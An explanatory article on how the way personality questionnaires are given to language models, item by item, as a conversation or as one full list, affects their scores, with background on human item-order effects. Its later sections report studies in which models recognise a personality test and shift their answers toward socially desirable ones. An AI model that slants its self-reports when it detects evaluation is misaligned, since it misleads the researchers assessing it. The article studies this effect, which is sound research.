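# Giving Personality Questionnaires to Language Models One Item at a Time or All at Once

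## What are the ways of giving a personality inventory to a language model?

A personality inventory is a questionnaire of short statements about a person, such as "I worry about things". The respondent rates each statement on a scale, and the ratings add up to scores for traits such as extraversion. Psychologists wrote these inventories for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some researchers want to describe the character a model shows its users. Others ask the model to answer as a particular person would, hoping that simulated respondents can replace human ones in some studies.

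A person usually fills in an inventory from top to bottom and remembers at least part of it along the way. With a language model, the researcher decides how much of the inventory the model can see when it gives each answer. The researcher can show it each statement alone, show it each statement along with all the earlier ones and the model's own ratings, or show it the whole list at once.

### Items, keying and trait scores

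Most of this research measures the Big Five: openness to experience (imagination, interest in ideas), conscientiousness (order, diligence), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (sympathy, cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry, irritation and low mood). Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, trace the framework to psychologists who collected everyday words for personality. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of measurements that rise and fall together, repeatedly yielded five groups of these words. Each trait is a matter of degree, so a person has a position on all five rather than belonging to a type.

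Each statement in an inventory is called an item. A single item is a poor measure of a trait because the answer also depends on how the respondent reads that sentence, so every inventory has more than one item per trait. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory has two per trait, and *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) introduced a 20-item form with four. The full 60-item form of the revised Big Five Inventory (BFI-2) has twelve per trait, and the IPIP-NEO-300, the longest inventory in common use with language models, has sixty.

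Agreeing with an item can raise or lower the trait score, depending on how the item is keyed. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, illustrate this with two neuroticism items. Agreeing with "I worry about things", which is forward-keyed, raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool", which is reverse-keyed, lowers it.

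Many inventories draw on the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. Its five response options, from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate", are scored 1 to 5 for forward-keyed items and 5 to 1 for reverse-keyed items, where an answer r becomes 6 − r. The trait score is the sum of these values. Many studies divide the sum by the number of items, which keeps the score between 1 and 5 whatever the length of the inventory.

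The neuroticism scale of the Mini-IPIP6, an extended version of the 20-item form, is short enough to score by hand. IPIP lists four items for it, two of each keying. The answers here are invented:

| Item | Keying | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have frequent mood swings | forward | Moderately Inaccurate | 2 |
| Get upset easily | forward | Neither Inaccurate nor Accurate | 3 |
| Am relaxed most of the time | reverse | Moderately Accurate | 2 |
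| Seldom feel blue | reverse | Very Accurate | 1 |

The sum is 8 on a scale from 4 to 20, and the mean is 2.0, so this respondent is fairly low in neuroticism.

Reverse-keyed items protect the score against response bias, the habit of choosing one end of the scale regardless of an item's content. A respondent who ticks "Moderately Accurate" for two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items gets 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12, a mean of 3.0, which is the middle of the scale. On the two forward-keyed items alone, the same habit would produce a 4.0 and look like a trait. Five of the 56 language models to which Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 returned the same number for every item. The inventory's neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so a model that always answers 5 scores 3.2, which looks unremarkable.

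### What a model has in view when it answers

A language model's context window holds all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can draw on while it writes a response. As Anthropic's *Context windows* points out, these include the response itself, so the beginning of a long answer is part of the context for the rest.

Researchers mostly reach a model through an API, which lets their own program send text and receive a reply. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, each request for text is independent and stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from earlier requests unless the program sends it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default, in which the program continues a conversation by sending the full history with every new request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers keep the history for a short time. The model's weights, the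 numbers it learned in training, don't change between requests, so earlier inventory items and answers can affect a later answer only if they are in the model's context.

A program that sends 60 items one after another holds a conversation with the model only if each request includes the earlier items and answers. If it leaves them out, every item reaches the model in an empty context, and the order of the items doesn't affect the model's answers.

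An experimenter can also show a model answers that it never gave, because, as Anthropic notes, developers can write the earlier replies in a conversation themselves. This is hard to do with a human respondent.

### Three modes and their formulas

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three ways of presenting the questions. In single-item administration, each item gets a new context. In sequential administration, the items follow one another in a single conversation that keeps the earlier items and answers. In whole-inventory administration, all items appear in one prompt, and the model answers them in one response. QSTN calls this last mode "battery", a word psychologists also use for a set of several tests.

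Suppose that a model answers the four neuroticism items in the order of the table above and has reached the third, "Am relaxed most of the time". The text in its context depends on the mode:

| Mode | Items in view at the third answer | Own answers in view |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | Am relaxed most of the time | none |
| Sequential | Have frequent mood swings; Get upset easily; Am relaxed most of the time | first and second |
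| Whole-inventory | Have frequent mood swings; Get upset easily; Am relaxed most of the time; Seldom feel blue | first and second |

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the items and r₁, …, rₙ the answers. A language model does not hold one fixed answer to an item. It assigns a probability to each option, and p(rₜ | qₜ) is the probability of answer rₜ given that item qₜ is in the context. The instructions, and any description of a person whom the model is to play, stand in the context in every mode, so the formulas leave them out. The sign ∏ means that the terms for t = 1 to n are multiplied together. The probability of a complete set of answers is then:

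Single-item: P(r₁, …, rₙ) = ∏ p(rₜ | qₜ)

Sequential: P(r₁, …, rₙ) = ∏ p(rₜ | q₁, …, qₜ, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Whole-inventory: P(r₁, …, rₙ) = ∏ p(rₜ | q₁, …, qₙ, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

In the first formula, the answers are independent. Suppose a model rates "Have frequent mood swings" a 4 in half of all runs, and does the same for "Get upset easily". With separate contexts, it gives two 4s in a quarter of the runs, because the second answer cannot depend on the first. In one conversation, a 4 on the first item might raise the probability of a 4 on the second to 0.9, so that two 4s appear in 45 percent of the runs. The answers are then more consistent, although the model and the items are the same.

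The second and third formulas differ only in how far the list of items extends. For the first item, sequential administration is identical to single-item administration because there is no history yet, whereas a model given the whole inventory at once already has every later item in its context. By the last item, both contexts contain all the items and all the earlier answers, and only the layout differs. The sequential context alternates questions and replies, while the whole-inventory context lists all the items and then the ratings.

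The other items and the model's own answers are therefore two separate influences. Seeing several neuroticism items together may reveal what the questionnaire is about, even before the model has answered any of them. Once the model has given some ratings, they also form a record that its next rating can agree or conflict with. Comparing single-item scores with whole-inventory scores cannot separate these influences, because both change at once. To separate them, an experimenter has to build other contexts. The experimenter can show the full list but ask for a single answer per call, which gives p(rₜ | q₁, …, qₙ) with no earlier answers in the context, or keep the conversation but replace the model's earlier answers with different ones.

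### Who asks in which way, and why

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave the IPIP-NEO-300 and the 44-item Big Five Inventory to 18 models, one item at a time. For each item, they had the model score possible continuations of the prompt, such as "1" to "5", instead of writing an answer, and took the ranking of the probabilities as its choice. The advantage of scoring items separately is that the content of other items cannot influence the answer, and the order of the items cannot add measurement error.

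With a fixed prompt and isolated items, a model gives the same probabilities each time, as the first formula shows, so there is no variation between respondents from which to compute statistics such as reliability. Serapio-García and colleagues created variation by putting short self-descriptions before the items ("I like to remodel homes") and varying the wording of the instructions and the answer scale. They ran each test 1,250 times, using the same combination of texts for all the items of one simulated respondent. Answers to different items could then rise and fall together across respondents, but only through the text they shared.

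Meyer and colleagues also used a fresh chat for every item as their reference condition, and ran sequential presentation as a check on the open-weight models. Six instruments from a set on risk-taking could not be presented as isolated items because their questions depend on what the respondent did before. For these, the researchers took each model through the recorded answers of 1,507 human participants and measured the probabilities it gave to the next answer at every step.

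Researchers who keep earlier items in the conversation tend to justify this by how people use language models. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing personality in context, argues that isolated questions ignore prior interactions, whereas earlier turns shape later ones in long conversations with tutoring systems and social chatbots. On this view, clearing the context before each item tests the model in a situation that users seldom meet. The argument has merit, but a conversation with a user rarely consists of sixty self-ratings, so the history in a sequential test is not typical either. *PTCBENCH* (2026), which measures how scores shift after events such as the loss of a job, falls between the two approaches. It presents items one by one and keeps a history, but the influence of earlier exchanges fades with distance, as in human memory.

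Researchers may also keep the items in a fixed order to make results comparable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) presents the items in each instrument's original order so that every model gets the same sequence, in both Chinese and English and across repeated independent runs.

Giving a model the whole inventory at once is the closest equivalent to handing a person the printed form. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives the 44-item Big Five Inventory as a single block. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) has a model predict a participant's answers on other questionnaires from the participant's ratings of 20 Big Five items. It asks for many predictions in one prompt by default, but includes a condition with one question per prompt to test whether asking several at once distorts the results.

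Di Cursi and colleagues had four models read a Facebook user's posts and fill in the BFI-2 as that user, both with all 60 items in one prompt and with a separate prompt for each item. The single prompt needs only one call per user, but they saw two risks in it. A model with a small context window may lose part of the text, and a model may attend less to each item. Separate prompts avoid both risks but need 60 calls per user, each of which repeats the posts. When the input was a short list of trait scores instead of long posts, losing text was no longer a risk, and they used only the single prompt, which let the model express the profile jointly across all items.

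### What each mode costs, and where long lists fail

Kreutner and colleagues measured the calls, tokens and time needed for a survey, not a personality inventory. The survey has 16 questions about how warmly a respondent feels towards various social groups, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters answered them in the role of a described person. The calls and tokens below are for one simulated respondent. The time is for a full run with 7,530 respondents and three repetitions on two H100 graphics processors.

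| Mode | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 16 | 8,216 | 288 | 9:29 |
| Whole-inventory | 1 | 723 | 142 | 1:35 |
| Single-item | 16 | 4,288 | 288 | 3:22 |

The input figures differ because each mode repeats a different amount of text. A single-item call takes 268 tokens on average, mostly for the description of the person and the instructions, which every call repeats. With all questions in one prompt, this fixed part appears once, and each further question adds about 30 tokens. A sequential run repeats the fixed part as often as a single-item run does, and each call also includes every earlier question and answer, at about 33 tokens per pair. The total for these earlier questions and answers grows with the square of the number of items. At the same text lengths, 120 items would take roughly 3,900 input tokens as one list, 32,000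 as separate items and 266,000 as a conversation. Software can reduce the repeated processing by storing the part of a prompt that it has already processed, as QSTN does for models that run locally, but the sequential run was still the slowest by far. Its calls for one respondent also have to run in order, because each needs the previous answer.

Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single list as the default for studies with long descriptions of people, for these reasons and because it matched human answers at least as well for most of the larger models. They also advise researchers to test the choice for their own model and task.

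A model given a long list may also leave some items unanswered. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to save calls by sending all 120 items of the IPIP-NEO-120 to a DeepSeek model in a single request, but received only about 50 answers. ChatGPT returned at most 101. The size of the context window is unlikely to be the cause, since 120 short statements come to a few thousand tokens. Missing answers distort the scores. A sum over twenty items is too low if five are missing, and in a bare list of ratings one skipped item shifts all the following answers to the wrong statements. Di Cursi and colleagues guarded against such shifts by asking for each answer to be labelled with its item number. They had a different problem with Gemma, one of their smaller models. When the user's posts exceeded roughly 3,500 words, the prompt no longer fitted, so the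 software cut it off and the output became invalid.

Bai and colleagues chose to present the items in six groups of 20 and merged the answers afterwards. They tested the stability of five simulated characters, each with a full and a shortened description, by repeating the inventory 300 times per description. This took 1,800 calls per description, compared with 36,000 if each item had been sent separately. The number of items in one prompt, the batch size, can range from one to the full inventory. If every group gets a fresh context, an answer depends on the 20 items in its own group and the answers already given there, but not on the other five groups. The choice of which items to group together is therefore also part of the measurement.

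## How do items influence one another when people fill in an inventory?

People almost never answer a personality item by itself. Practically all popular inventories print their items as a list, and most computer versions keep this layout, according to Hetzel's (2013) thesis on questionnaire layout, *Effekte des Itempool-Präsentationsformats*. In a list, respondents can read ahead, look back at earlier ratings and change them.

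This matters for norms, the distributions of scores in a reference group. A neuroticism score of 3.4 is high or low only compared with those scores. The people in the reference group filled in the whole list, so their scores already include any carryover, the influence of earlier items or answers on later ones.

### Local independence

Most statistical models of questionnaires assume that answers to different items are related only through the trait. Let θ be a person's position on the trait. The assumption, called local independence, is then:

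P(r₁, …, rₙ | θ) = ∏ p(rₜ | θ)

In a whole population, people who agree with "Get upset easily" also tend to agree with "Have frequent mood swings", because some people are more neurotic than others. But among people with the same level of neuroticism, the first answer should not help predict the second. In *Does Item Order or Context Matter?* (Snider-Lotz, Andrich and colleagues, 2004), Andrich gives a practical reason for this assumption, which is that testers do not want one item to imply the answer to another. He adds that only data can show whether a particular set of items meets the assumption with a particular group of people.

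Carryover breaks the assumption because the second answer then depends on the first as well as on the trait. A small invented model shows the consequence:

x₁ = 0.6θ + e₁

x₂ = 0.6θ + e₂ + 0.25e₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the answers to two items, θ is the trait, with a variance of 1, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated chance influences, such as an odd reading of a word, each with a variance of 0.64. Without the last term, the two answers correlate at 0.36, entirely because of the trait. The last term adds a quarter of the first answer's chance influence to the second answer. This raises the correlation between the answers to 0.51, but the second item measures the trait slightly less well, with its correlation with the trait falling from 0.60 to 0.59.

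Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, does not separate the two sources of agreement, because it depends on the number of items and how strongly they correlate. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.36 have an alpha of 0.85, and ten with an average correlation of 0.51 have an alpha of 0.91.

### Do later items measure better?

To test whether answering one item affects the answers to later ones, Knowles (1988), in *Item context effects on personality scales*, made many forms of the same questionnaire so that every item appeared in every position. This design separates the effect of an item's position from the effect of its content. Şahin (2021), in *Effect of Item Order on Certain Psychometric Properties*, recounts that in Knowles's study position did not affect the average answer but did affect reliability. The later an item came, the more closely the answer to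 it followed the respondent's total score. Knowles's explanation is that answering an item "leaves a residue" that makes the next answers more reliable. On this account, the respondent works out what trait the questionnaire is about, keeps it in mind, and interprets each new item as a question about that trait.

Paulhus and Vazire, in *The Self-Report Method*, describe a similar process in which respondents try to make sense of a test and grow more confident in their interpretation as they see more items. Most Big Five inventories mix the items of the five traits, which hides the pattern at first, but a respondent may still see it after enough repetition.

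Hamilton and Shuminsky (1990) proposed instead that questions about oneself make people more self-aware, and that self-aware people answer more consistently. Sparks, Cary and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Role of Item Sequencing of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire‐15* that the rise with position was stronger when participants were less focused. That fits the proposal, since someone who starts out self-aware has little to gain from the first few items. But self-awareness is unlikely to be the only cause, because a similar drift occurs in tests with no questions about the self. *The Prediction of Students' Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* describes it in Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, and cites a few studies that attribute such drift to learning.

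In *Context and serial-order effects in personality measurement* (1994), Steinberg questioned whether the effect was general at all. Steinberg used item response theory, which describes each item by a curve. In a common version, the probability of agreeing is

P(agree | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the trait level at which half of the respondents agree, and a is the slope, meaning how sharply the item separates people above that level from people below it. If answering questions about a trait sharpened all later answers, slopes should rise with position whatever the items say. Steinberg found that more specific effects could explain the earlier results: what mattered was the content of the particular item together with its place in the list. An average over many items can therefore show a smooth rise even if only some of them change.

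Such effects can occur between just two questions. *The consequences of pairing questions* (Steinberg, 2001) reports a later experiment in which respondents read short descriptions of situations that might make a person angry. Some answered a single question about each situation, while others answered two, one about how angry they would feel and one about how likely they would be to show it. For some items, adding the second question changed how extreme the answers were.

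Newer work with larger samples has found less evidence that items influence one another. *Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation* looked for carryover between neighbouring items in personality inventories given to 742 and 205 people, each of whom got the items in a different random order. If an answer affects those right after it, two items should correlate more strongly when they appear close together. The researchers expected a strong effect that would fade quickly with distance, but found none. This counts against the simple idea that people copy their last answer, but it doesn't quite refute Knowles, whose questionnaires each measured one trait and whose effect built up over many items.

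### Answers that create what they report

Feldman and Lynch (1988), in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, considered the possibility that respondents have no answer until they are asked. A person who has never considered whether they are "full of ideas" has to work out an answer on the spot. They can then use that answer as evidence when they rate a related item, such as having a vivid imagination. The two ratings then agree, which looks like proof of a stable trait even though the questionnaire helped produce the agreement. Feldman and Lynch called this effect self-generated validity.

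In their theory, a respondent bases a later answer on an earlier one if the earlier answer comes to mind and seems more informative than whatever else comes to mind. Someone who clearly remembers many dull parties doesn't need their previous answer to decide whether they enjoy parties. Carryover should therefore be strongest when people know little about themselves or have never thought about the matter.

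Personality items seem to meet the first condition of the theory at least in part. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* had people answer the same self-descriptive items repeatedly. Differences between people were fairly stable, but individual answers sometimes changed, and people were slower and less confident when they gave the answer they chose less often. This suggests that people construct an answer when they read the item instead of recalling a stored one. They still draw on something lasting when they do so, because the differences between people were fairly stable.

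Self-generated validity can also affect what people do after the questionnaire. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005), in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, compared consumers who had answered a survey about their purchase intentions with similar consumers who had not. The correlation between estimated intentions and later purchases was on average 58 percent greater in the surveyed group, because the survey had made people act more in line with their intentions. The result may not carry over to personality inventories, since people have had much longer to form a view of their own sociability than of their next purchase.

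An earlier question can pull a later answer towards it, which psychologists call assimilation, or push it away. In a well-known experiment that Şahin describes, people rated their happiness with their dating life and with life in general. The two ratings correlated at 0.16 when the general question came first and at 0.55 when the dating question came first, because respondents who had just thought about dating used it to judge their life in general.

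Contrast, in which an earlier answer pushes a later one away from it, can arise when respondents deliberately leave out what they have just reported. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) asked about satisfaction with marriage and with life as a whole, and found correlations from 0.18 to 0.67 depending on the order and introduction of the questions. The correlation was lowest when the introduction presented the two questions as a pair. Having already reported on their marriage, respondents took the general question to be about everything else. If someone has a happy marriage and a miserable job, leaving out the marriage lowers their life rating and moves it away from their marriage rating.

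### Grouped and mixed items

Grouping an inventory's items by trait makes each trait obvious and puts related items side by side, so it should strengthen any carryover between answers. Schell and Oswald (2013) tested this on a large sample of university students with an IPIP version of the Big Five. Each student received one of three forms, with the items in random order, sorted by trait, or cycling through the traits one item at a time. The order did not affect the measurement model or the internal consistency, and most of the correlations between traits did not differ significantly across the forms.

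Two other comparisons of grouped and mixed items found slightly higher internal consistency when items were grouped. Sadurska (2021), in *How should you order the questions in a personality assessment or survey?*, gave 81 Big Five items to 703 people and found an average alpha of 0.94 with grouped items, 0.93 with a random order for each person and 0.91 with one fixed order for everyone. Carryover between neighbouring items could explain why grouping gave the highest alpha, but not why random order gave a higher alpha than the fixed order.

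Şahin's own experiment used a scale on "cyberloafing", the habit of shopping, gaming or chatting online during lectures. With 430 students, alpha was higher in the grouped form for all five subscales, by 0.01 to 0.04. The average total was lower in the grouped form, 69.2 against 74.5, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Pawirosetiko (2022), in *Considering construct strength and personality differences on susceptibility to context effects*, also found lower scores with grouped items than with randomised ones, and warned that this could matter for people near a clinical threshold. Respondents may admit less when a block of similar questions reveals what the researcher is measuring, but neither result establishes that.

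Average Big Five scores seem to move less. Sadurska found no significant difference on any of the five traits. *The Item Context Effect* reports four experiments in which 4,895 people answered unrelated items, items with the same or the opposite keying, or nothing before they reached those of two inventories with only 10 and 18 items. The answers and the correlations within each trait hardly changed. However, measurement invariance, the requirement that items relate to their traits in the same way in every group, did not hold across the conditions. Inventories this short also leave little room for a gradual effect like Knowles's.

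Grouping items can also distort the number of traits a questionnaire appears to measure. *Discriminant Validity Where There Should Be None* shows that when researchers place items from one scale in separate blocks, the blocks can look like measures of different traits. Anyone who splits an inventory into batches for a language model faces the same risk.

### Which of these mechanisms could apply to a language model?

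A respondent only needs to see the items to work out what a questionnaire is about. If people answer later items more consistently because they have recognised the trait, a model that receives the whole inventory in one prompt should answer more consistently from the first item on. A model that receives the items one at a time should become more consistent gradually, as people do.

Self-generated answers depend on earlier ratings as well as earlier items, so they could affect a model in both sequential and whole-inventory administration, from the second answer onwards. Feldman and Lynch's two conditions suggest a stronger effect in models than in people. The model's context still contains a rating from forty items ago word for word, whereas a person would have partly forgotten it. A model answering as itself also has no record of its own conduct to check a new item against, the way a person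 can check it against a lifetime of memories. Assimilation and contrast could also occur in both modes, because each requires only a neighbouring question or answer.

Fatigue and boredom are different, since they depend on a body and on motivation that declines. They may matter less in people than one would expect. Bäckström and Björklund (2019), in *Is reliability compromised towards the end of long personality inventories?*, gave about 500 items in individual random orders to 2,352 volunteers and found no loss of reliability in the second half. A model may do worse on a long list, for instance by skipping items, but not because it is tired. Self-awareness in Hamilton and Shuminsky's sense has no obvious counterpart in models either.

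Single-item administration removes all these influences, and no ordinary human procedure does the same. The closest common procedure shows each item on its own page and doesn't let people go back. Hetzel compared this format with the usual list and with a card-sorting task in an online study of 392 people who filled in a Big Five inventory. Average scores were equivalent. The one-per-page answers were a slightly better fit to the Rasch model, a strict form of item response theory that assumes local independence. But people still remember something of the earlier items after turning the page, so the format resembles sequential administration more than a series of fresh contexts.

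A true counterpart would need a different person for every item, each answering only one question. Knowles's design does this to a small extent, because every item came first for some respondents. Data like this can give an average answer for each item without carryover, but not an individual's trait score or alpha, which both require several answers from the same person.

When researchers compare a model's single-item score with human norms, the difference therefore has two parts:

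model (single-item) − people (list) = [model (list) − people (list)] + [model (single-item) − model (list)]

The first bracket compares the model with people under similar conditions, and the second is the effect of the procedure on the model. In people, changing the order and layout of items has mostly moved average scores by a fifth of a standard deviation or less. These results can't be used to estimate the second bracket, because none of the studies took away respondents' memory of the other items. Researchers have to measure that effect on the model by giving it the same inventory both one item at a time and all at once.

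## How far do trait scores move when more items share a prompt, and why?

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight language models a 100-item Big Five inventory from the IPIP, raising the number of items per prompt in steps from 1 to 20. Each batch went into a new chat session. The instructions were close to those for human participants, but also told the model to reply with exactly as many numbers as there were items. One run through the inventory took 100 requests with single items and five with batches of 20.

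### The size of the shift

The effect was largest in GPT-4, which Salecha and colleagues tested in its June 2023 version. These are its average scores over 30 runs, on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.95 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 |
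| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 |

On average, the scores moved by 1.20 standard deviations of the human distribution. If human scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th. Grouping related items moved the scores of Şahin's human respondents by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

All five scores moved in the direction people tend to prefer, towards a calmer, more sociable, more diligent, kinder and more curious character. Salecha and colleagues therefore call the effect social desirability bias, psychologists' term for a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good.

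The comparison across models uses batches of 10 instead of 20. The figures are averages over the five traits, ignoring the sign of each change:

| Model | Shift from 1 to 10 items, in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
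| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

Scores shifted towards the desirable end in every model, but GPT-4's moved about six times as far as Llama 2's. Among models from the same developer, scores moved more in the newer or larger one. Llama 3 is the same size as Llama 2, but its scores moved more than five times as far, so size alone cannot explain the differences.

Bai and colleagues used groups of 20 items because longer lists came back incomplete, and for a model like GPT-4 that choice alone could move a score by a full standard deviation. In *Beyond BFI*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave a different inventory, the Big Five Inventory, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Scores also shifted substantially when they changed only the number of questions per prompt or whether the prompt included the earlier dialogue. They take this as a sign that the inventory is unreliable for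 language models, but do not examine whether the shifts favour desirable answers.

It is doubtful that the single-item score is the true one and that the larger batch distorts it, as calling the shift a bias suggests. GPT-4's single-item scores all lie within 0.64 points of 3, the middle of the scale. Meyer and colleagues found the same clustering in their 56 models and attribute 81 to 90 percent of the differences between those models to response bias. A score near 3 could therefore reflect either a moderate character or little sensitivity to the items' content. The experiment measures the gap between two procedures, but by itself it cannot show which comes closer to anything stable in the model.

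### Does the model recognise a personality test?

According to Salecha and colleagues, scores shift because, as more items appear together, the model recognises that it is taking a personality test and then answers in the way that makes a good impression.

To test the first step, Salecha and colleagues showed the models randomly chosen items and asked where the questions came from. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, while PaLM 2 managed 55 percent and GPT-3.5 45 percent. They note that the models that recognised the survey more often also tended to shift more, but the relationship is loose. Claude 3 recognised the survey twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet Claude 3 Opus shifted only a little more than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku shifted less. Also, a model that can name the source of some questions when asked may not take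 it into account when asked only for ratings.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 directly in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, then gave it a single item. Its scores moved towards the desirable end about as far as they did when it saw five items together without being told.

Larger batches mix two influences, the other items and the model's own earlier ratings. When the prompt has one item and a label, the context contains neither. In the notation used earlier, the experiment compares p(rₜ | qₜ) with p(rₜ | label, qₜ), and neither term includes an earlier rating. A shift of this size therefore doesn't require earlier answers. It cannot have come from self-generated validity, in which a respondent uses one answer as evidence for the next, or from a wish to stay consistent. The labelled single item also shows that the model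 doesn't have to answer any questions to work out the nature of the survey, whereas Stanford HAI's *large language models just want to be liked*, a summary from the university institute where some of the work took place, describes it as doing so after answering a handful.

But the label reproduces only the effect of about five items. GPT-4's scores moved by 0.71 points with ten items and by about 0.82 with twenty. It already recognised the survey more than nine times out of ten with five items, so more frequent recognition can hardly explain the increase from ten to twenty. Twenty items may make the questionnaire's purpose more prominent, the length of the list may matter, or the model may be following its own ratings from earlier in the batch. The CAPE experiments found that profiles shift when a conversation keeps its history, so earlier exchanges can have an effect of their own.

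Several variations of the experiment rule out simpler causes. Paraphrased items produced similar shifts, so the effect does not depend on the exact published wording. The shift also persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). Item order made little difference, whether the researchers kept the original order, shuffled the items within each trait or shuffled the whole inventory.

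The full shuffle is the most informative of these. The inventory has 20 items for each trait, so an item in a random batch of five appears, on average, with fewer than one other item on the same trait. A model that only looks for related items can't learn much from such a batch about how to rate a neuroticism item. This doesn't fit well with Knowles's explanation for the drift in people, which is that respondents gradually work out which trait the questionnaire is about. The models are more likely picking up the general kind of questionnaire from the five mixed items.

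### Is it only a habit of agreeing?

Larger batches might simply make a model agree more with the items. To test this, Salecha and colleagues used negations to write two versions of the inventory for GPT-4, one with every item forward-keyed and one with every item reverse-keyed. If the model only agreed more, its scores on all five traits would rise in the forward-keyed version and fall in the reverse-keyed one. Neuroticism would move in the socially undesirable direction in the first version, and the other four traits would do so in the second.

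The shift towards desirable answers survived both changes. It was 1.15 standard deviations when every item was forward-keyed and 0.54 when every item was reverse-keyed, compared with about 1.2 for the standard inventory. Reverse-keying every item removed roughly half of the shift, but this doesn't clearly show that agreement caused that half. The standard inventory mixes the two keyings, so if agreement and desirability simply added up, its shift should lie between those of the two rewritten versions, but it is slightly larger than both.

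The negated items themselves probably weaken the effect. Salecha and colleagues point out that reverse-keyed items often form a separate group in factor analyses of human answers, and probably differ in meaning for a language model too. A model may also handle a sentence with an added "not" less reliably, which would make its answers noisier regardless of any desirability bias. Salecha and colleagues recommend reverse-keying as the simplest remedy for that bias. That is reasonable if the aim is a smaller shift, but a smaller shift doesn't show that the score is more accurate if the items have become harder to read.

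High internal consistency does not guarantee stable scores either. Salecha and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8 for each trait, which most researchers would accept as reliable, in the same models whose scores changed with the batch size.

### Good impressions, typical answers and long lists

The labelling experiment supports the claim that recognising the test changes the answers, but it is weaker evidence about why they move towards the desirable end. A model that recognises a personality test might be trying to look good, or it might be reproducing the way people usually fill in such tests, which is to describe themselves favourably.

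O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, provides material for comparing these two possibilities. In April 2025, O'Malley asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 to answer four health questionnaires as a random member of the public. Each model answered every questionnaire 100 times with each item in a separate call, and 100 times with all the items together. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the four models, next to a published average for the general population:

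| Questionnaire | Items asked singly | Items asked together | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol use (AUDIT) | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (FANTASTIC) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

High scores are undesirable on the first three questionnaires and desirable on the last. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the model gave significantly more desirable answers when all the items were in one prompt. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o's answers barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when given the full list.

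O'Malley considers social desirability the simplest explanation, but the human averages are also consistent with a model using the full questionnaire to work out how an ordinary respondent would answer. Most people do not have moderate to severe anxiety, so answers that look better are also more realistic. The full questionnaire brought the score closer to the human average in 15 of the 16 combinations, though only barely in one of them. The exact distances mean little, because the averages come from particular populations and the prompt gave no age, sex or country. Still, estimating an ordinary respondent's answers would produce most of the same pattern, even in a model with no bias toward desirable answers.

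GPT-4's Big Five scores fit that explanation less well. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* cites human averages on the Big Five Inventory that can serve as a rough standard: 3.98 for openness, 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.18 for extraversion, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism. With batches of 20, GPT-4 went beyond the human average on every trait, and by a full point on neuroticism. Its single-item scores were closer to the human averages on every trait except openness. Typical answers could account for some of the movement, but a model that answered like the average person would not have gone past these averages. The comparison is inconclusive because the two inventories use different items.

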